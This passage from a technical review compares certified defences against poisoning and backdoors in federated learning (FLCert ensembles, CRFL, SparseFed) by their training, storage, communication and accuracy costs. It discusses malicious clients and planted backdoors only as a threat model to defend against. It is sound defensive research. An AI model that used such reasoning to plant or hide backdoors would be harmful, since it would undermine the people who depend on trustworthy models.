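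The Reddit ensemble has the same problem in a milder form. Each user takes part in training 25 times. If a single model were trained for 1,000 rounds with 100 users per round, each of the 80,000 users would take part 1.25 times on average, so the ensemble requires 20 times as much participation from each user.

The server can pick every client in every round when a group is two hospitals, but a group of two phones could train only when both were charging and on Wi-Fi. In a larger group, the server can pick whichever phones are available, but the group's model has more data to fit and may need more rounds.

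### Storing and querying the models

After training, the server has to store $N$ models and query them for every prediction. Cao and colleagues consider this affordable because a moderate $N$ is enough, compression can shrink the models, and the models can run in parallel. Whether it is affordable depends mostly on the size of one model. The following storage figures are simple arithmetic, not measurements. They assume four bytes per parameter for the image network and two for the language model:

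| Model | One copy | 500 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 image network, 6.6 million parameters | 26 MB | 13 GB |
| Language model, 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 7 TB |
| Adapters of 7 million parameters on one shared 7-billion-parameter base | 14 MB, plus 14 GB for the base | 21 GB |

An adapter is a small set of additional parameters that a client trains while the large base model stays fixed. Each adapter is assumed here to be a thousandth the size of the base. Adapters solve the storage problem but usually not the computing problem. If an adapter changes calculations throughout the network, the server has to run the whole base again for each of the 500 adapters. If the groups train only separate final layers, the base runs once per input and the 500 final layers add little computation, at least for a classifier with few labels.

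Running the models in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. With disjoint groups, a server that only needs to know whether a prediction is safe against a given number of attackers can often stop early. For example, a certificate for 20 attackers requires a lead of at most 41 votes after the correction for ties. If the first 271 of 500 models agree, the final lead will be at least 42 however the other 229 vote, so the server can skip them. When the vote is closer, the server has to run more models before it can decide.

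For a keyboard app, the models may have to fit on the phone. The largest Gboard models have about 10 million parameters, so 500 models of that size would occupy 20 GB at four bytes per parameter, and the phone would have to run all of them to suggest a word. The operator could run the vote on a server instead, but then the phone would have to send what the user types, which federated learning is supposed to keep on the phone.

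### One model with a thousand noisy copies

CRFL needs only one training run and adds negligible overhead to it. For prediction, Xie and colleagues make 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and reuse them for every test input. Ordinary randomized smoothing draws new noise for each input, so at 1,000 draws per input, 10,000 inputs require ten million draws. CRFL needs only 1,000 draws in total, although each covers all the model's parameters.

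The server can store only one model and the random seeds, and recreate each copy when needed. But it still evaluates 1,000 copies for each prediction, twice as many as an ensemble of 500 models. The objection that an ensemble needs hundreds of models therefore applies to training and storage, but not to the computing needed for predictions.

Making the certificates reliable for a whole test set takes even more copies. CRFL's error probability of 0.001 applies to each input separately. To keep the chance of any sampling error among 10,000 inputs at about 0.001, the server would have to divide the error probability for each input by 10,000. With 1,000 copies, this would raise the correction to the vote shares from 0.059 to 0.090. Bringing it back to 0.059 would take about 2,300 copies.

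### Training the same private model again and again

Differential privacy adds little time to a single training run. On Sent140, the tweet dataset, Xie and colleagues measured 6.11 seconds per round with clipping and noise and 6.06 seconds without. Certification adds much more computation because it requires repeating the whole training, 1,000 times in the main experiments.

At three rounds per model, training 1,000 models for Sent140 takes about five hours on the machine with four graphics processors that Xie and colleagues used. Calculating the certificates from the models' outputs then takes 0.04 seconds. Several machines could share the training, but it is simulated, so no real device downloads or uploads anything. In a real deployment, every run would involve the clients again. By the measure used for FLCert, 1,000 runs would require each client to take part about 37 times for Sent140,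 200 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for MNIST.

These numbers are manageable only because each model trains for one to three rounds. Google's older system took 38 days to train its Japanese keyboard model, so training 1,000 such models one after another would take 104 years. The newer system, which trains on servers, could in principle repeat the training without using the phones again, but Google would still have to pay for the computing.

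Each additional model also weakens privacy, so Xie and colleagues suggest choosing the number of models based on whether privacy or confidence in the certificate matters more. But a certificate requires a minimum number of models. In the MNIST setting with $\epsilon = 0.63$ and a 99% confidence bound, the sampling correction means that certifying a prediction against one attacker takes at least 48 models, even if every model gives the leading label a confidence of 1. Adding their privacy losses gives a combined $\epsilon$ of about 30, which is very weak privacy. With a single model, the correction is larger than 1, so no certificate is possible.

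The operator also has to store all the models whose average it certifies and query them for every prediction. This approach therefore needs as much storage, and as much computation per prediction, as an ensemble of the same size. All the clients may also have to contribute to every model.

### SparseFed's uploads

SparseFed trains one model and uses it for prediction. Its uploads are as large as FedAvg's because each client has to send its full update, even if the server then changes only 1,000 parameters. The server changes only the coordinates with the largest combined updates, and it cannot identify them until it has combined every client's update. For ResNet9, a full update is 26 MB per client per round.

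A device that already has the previous model can download only 1,000 new values and their positions, which take about 8 kB. But a phone that takes part only once has no previous model, so it has to download the full 26 MB.

To reduce uploads, Panda and colleagues propose a variant based on FetchSGD, which compresses updates with a count sketch. A count sketch is a table in which each row has a hash function that assigns every parameter to a cell and gives it a plus or minus sign. The client adds each parameter's signed change to its cell in every row. The server then adds up the clients' tables, which gives the same table as sketching the sum of their updates. To estimate one parameter's total change, the server looks up its cell in each row, reverses the sign where necessary and takes the median. Large changes remain detectable because the small changes that share their cells tend to cancel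 out.

A table with five rows of 100,000 cells would take 2 MB, a thirteenth of the full update. Panda and colleagues argue that SparseFed's robustness guarantee also holds for the variant because FetchSGD provably approximates the selection of the largest coordinates. However, errors in the sketch would increase the difference between the full update and the step the server takes, which would loosen SparseFed's bound.

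### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

A defence makes the model less accurate even when there is no attacker. For ensembles, the loss grows with the number of groups, because each model trains on less data. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, with 1,000 clients, the ensemble's accuracy was 12 percentage points below that of plain averaging, and CRFL's was 22 points below.

By a rough calculation, an ensemble that loses 12 points of accuracy has higher expected accuracy than the undefended model only if the chance of an attack is above about 16%. This assumes that an attack would reduce the undefended model to guessing, or 10% accuracy, and would not lower the ensemble's accuracy. It also leaves out backdoors, which can do serious harm without noticeably lowering average accuracy.

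Xie and colleagues found that most of CRFL's accuracy loss comes from the noise added during training, and little from the noisy vote at prediction time. For logistic regression, a server could avoid most of this loss by relying on the proof that compares the clean and attacked runs under the same random draws, which doesn't require training noise.

SparseFed's loss depends on how many coordinates the server changes per round. On CIFAR-10 without attackers, Panda and colleagues measured the following accuracies:

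| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No defence | 90.0% |
| Clipping alone | 88.0% |
| SparseFed, 50,000 coordinates | 87.0% |
| SparseFed, 5,000 coordinates | 83.2% |
| SparseFed, 1,000 coordinates | 79.8% |
| Clipping and noise for privacy | 70.5% |

With 50,000 coordinates, clipping accounts for two of the three percentage points of accuracy lost. Robust rules without a certificate can reduce accuracy just as much. In the same test, the trimmed mean and Bulyan reached 80% to 81% accuracy when set to tolerate two attackers per round, and the median and Krum did no better than guessing.

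For private training, the loss can be set against the number of attackers that the certificate could cover. The next table uses the accuracies that Xie and colleagues report for telling airplanes from birds, where guessing would give 50% and training without privacy gives 81.9%. The last column is the largest possible $K$ from their formula, for an image with perfect confidence:

| $\epsilon$ | Accuracy of one model | Points lost | Largest possible $K$ |
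|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 81.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.55 | 80.1% | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.37 | 77.9% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 0.24 | 73.1% | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| 0.15 | 64.4% | 17.5 | 13.8 |

The limit rises fastest over the first few points lost. Going from 0.88 to 0.37 loses about four points and nearly doubles the limit, while doubling it again loses another 13 or 14. At the bottom of the table, few images have near-perfect confidence, so most of the increase in the limit goes unused.

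Averaging more models can recover much of the lost accuracy. A single private model with $\epsilon = 0.53$ reached about 79% on this task, and the average of 100 models, each with $\epsilon = 0.53$, reached 86.5%, compared with 88.1% for FedAvg. But simply adding the $\epsilon$ values of the 100 models gives a combined $\epsilon$ of 53.

Example-level privacy also lowers accuracy. At the settings that certify against the most poisoned examples, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99.6% on MNIST and from 91.2% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10.

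### Shrinking an ensemble without losing the certificate

FLCert-D's proof relies on a malicious client affecting only its own group's model. Compressing each model separately preserves this property. If the server rounds each model's parameters by a fixed procedure, a group without attackers has the same compressed model in the clean and attacked runs. The proof then applies as long as the server counts the votes of the compressed models. Compressing the models jointly, for example by storing their differences from the average of all 500, could let one attacker change every model.

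Distillation combines the ensemble's models into a single model, the student. The server collects unlabelled inputs, labels them with the ensemble, and trains the student on the results. The student needs no more storage or computation than any other single model, but the ensemble's certificates don't automatically apply to it. If attackers change the ensemble's labels for a few training inputs, they change the student's parameters, which could affect its prediction for any input.

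The student keeps the full guarantee in one case, when the attackers cannot influence which inputs the server uses, the student trains only on the winning labels, its training is repeatable, and every winning label is certified against $m$ malicious clients. None of the labels can then change, so the student is exactly the model that clean training would have produced. All its predictions are certified against $m$ clients, including those for inputs with a trigger and inputs that would have split the ensemble almost evenly.

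This argument fails if even one label is uncertified. Discarding the uncertified inputs doesn't fix it, because attackers can change votes and so influence which inputs are discarded. Training the student on vote shares, which contain more information than the winning labels, also fails, because one malicious client can change a count from 350 votes to 349. In FLCert's equal-cost case, up to 27% of the test images have no certificate against 100 attackers. If the server distilled from 10,000 similar images, those attackers might be able to change up to 2,700 labels.

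Noise could limit this influence. Xie and colleagues describe an earlier method that takes a differentially private vote on users' label predictions. A student model trained only on the results of such a vote keeps the vote's privacy guarantee, so the formula for $K$ applies to it. But the certificate then tolerates only as few attackers as private training does, and it again covers an average over many runs, not one student.

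Sharing a base model is safer as long as the base comes from outside the federated training. If every group trains its own adapter on the same public model, each malicious client still affects only one vote. The certificate then compares the attacked system with a clean one built on the same base, so it would still hold if the public model already contained a planted backdoor, because both systems would contain it. A base trained on all the clients' updates would not work, because one malicious client could influence all 500 models through it.
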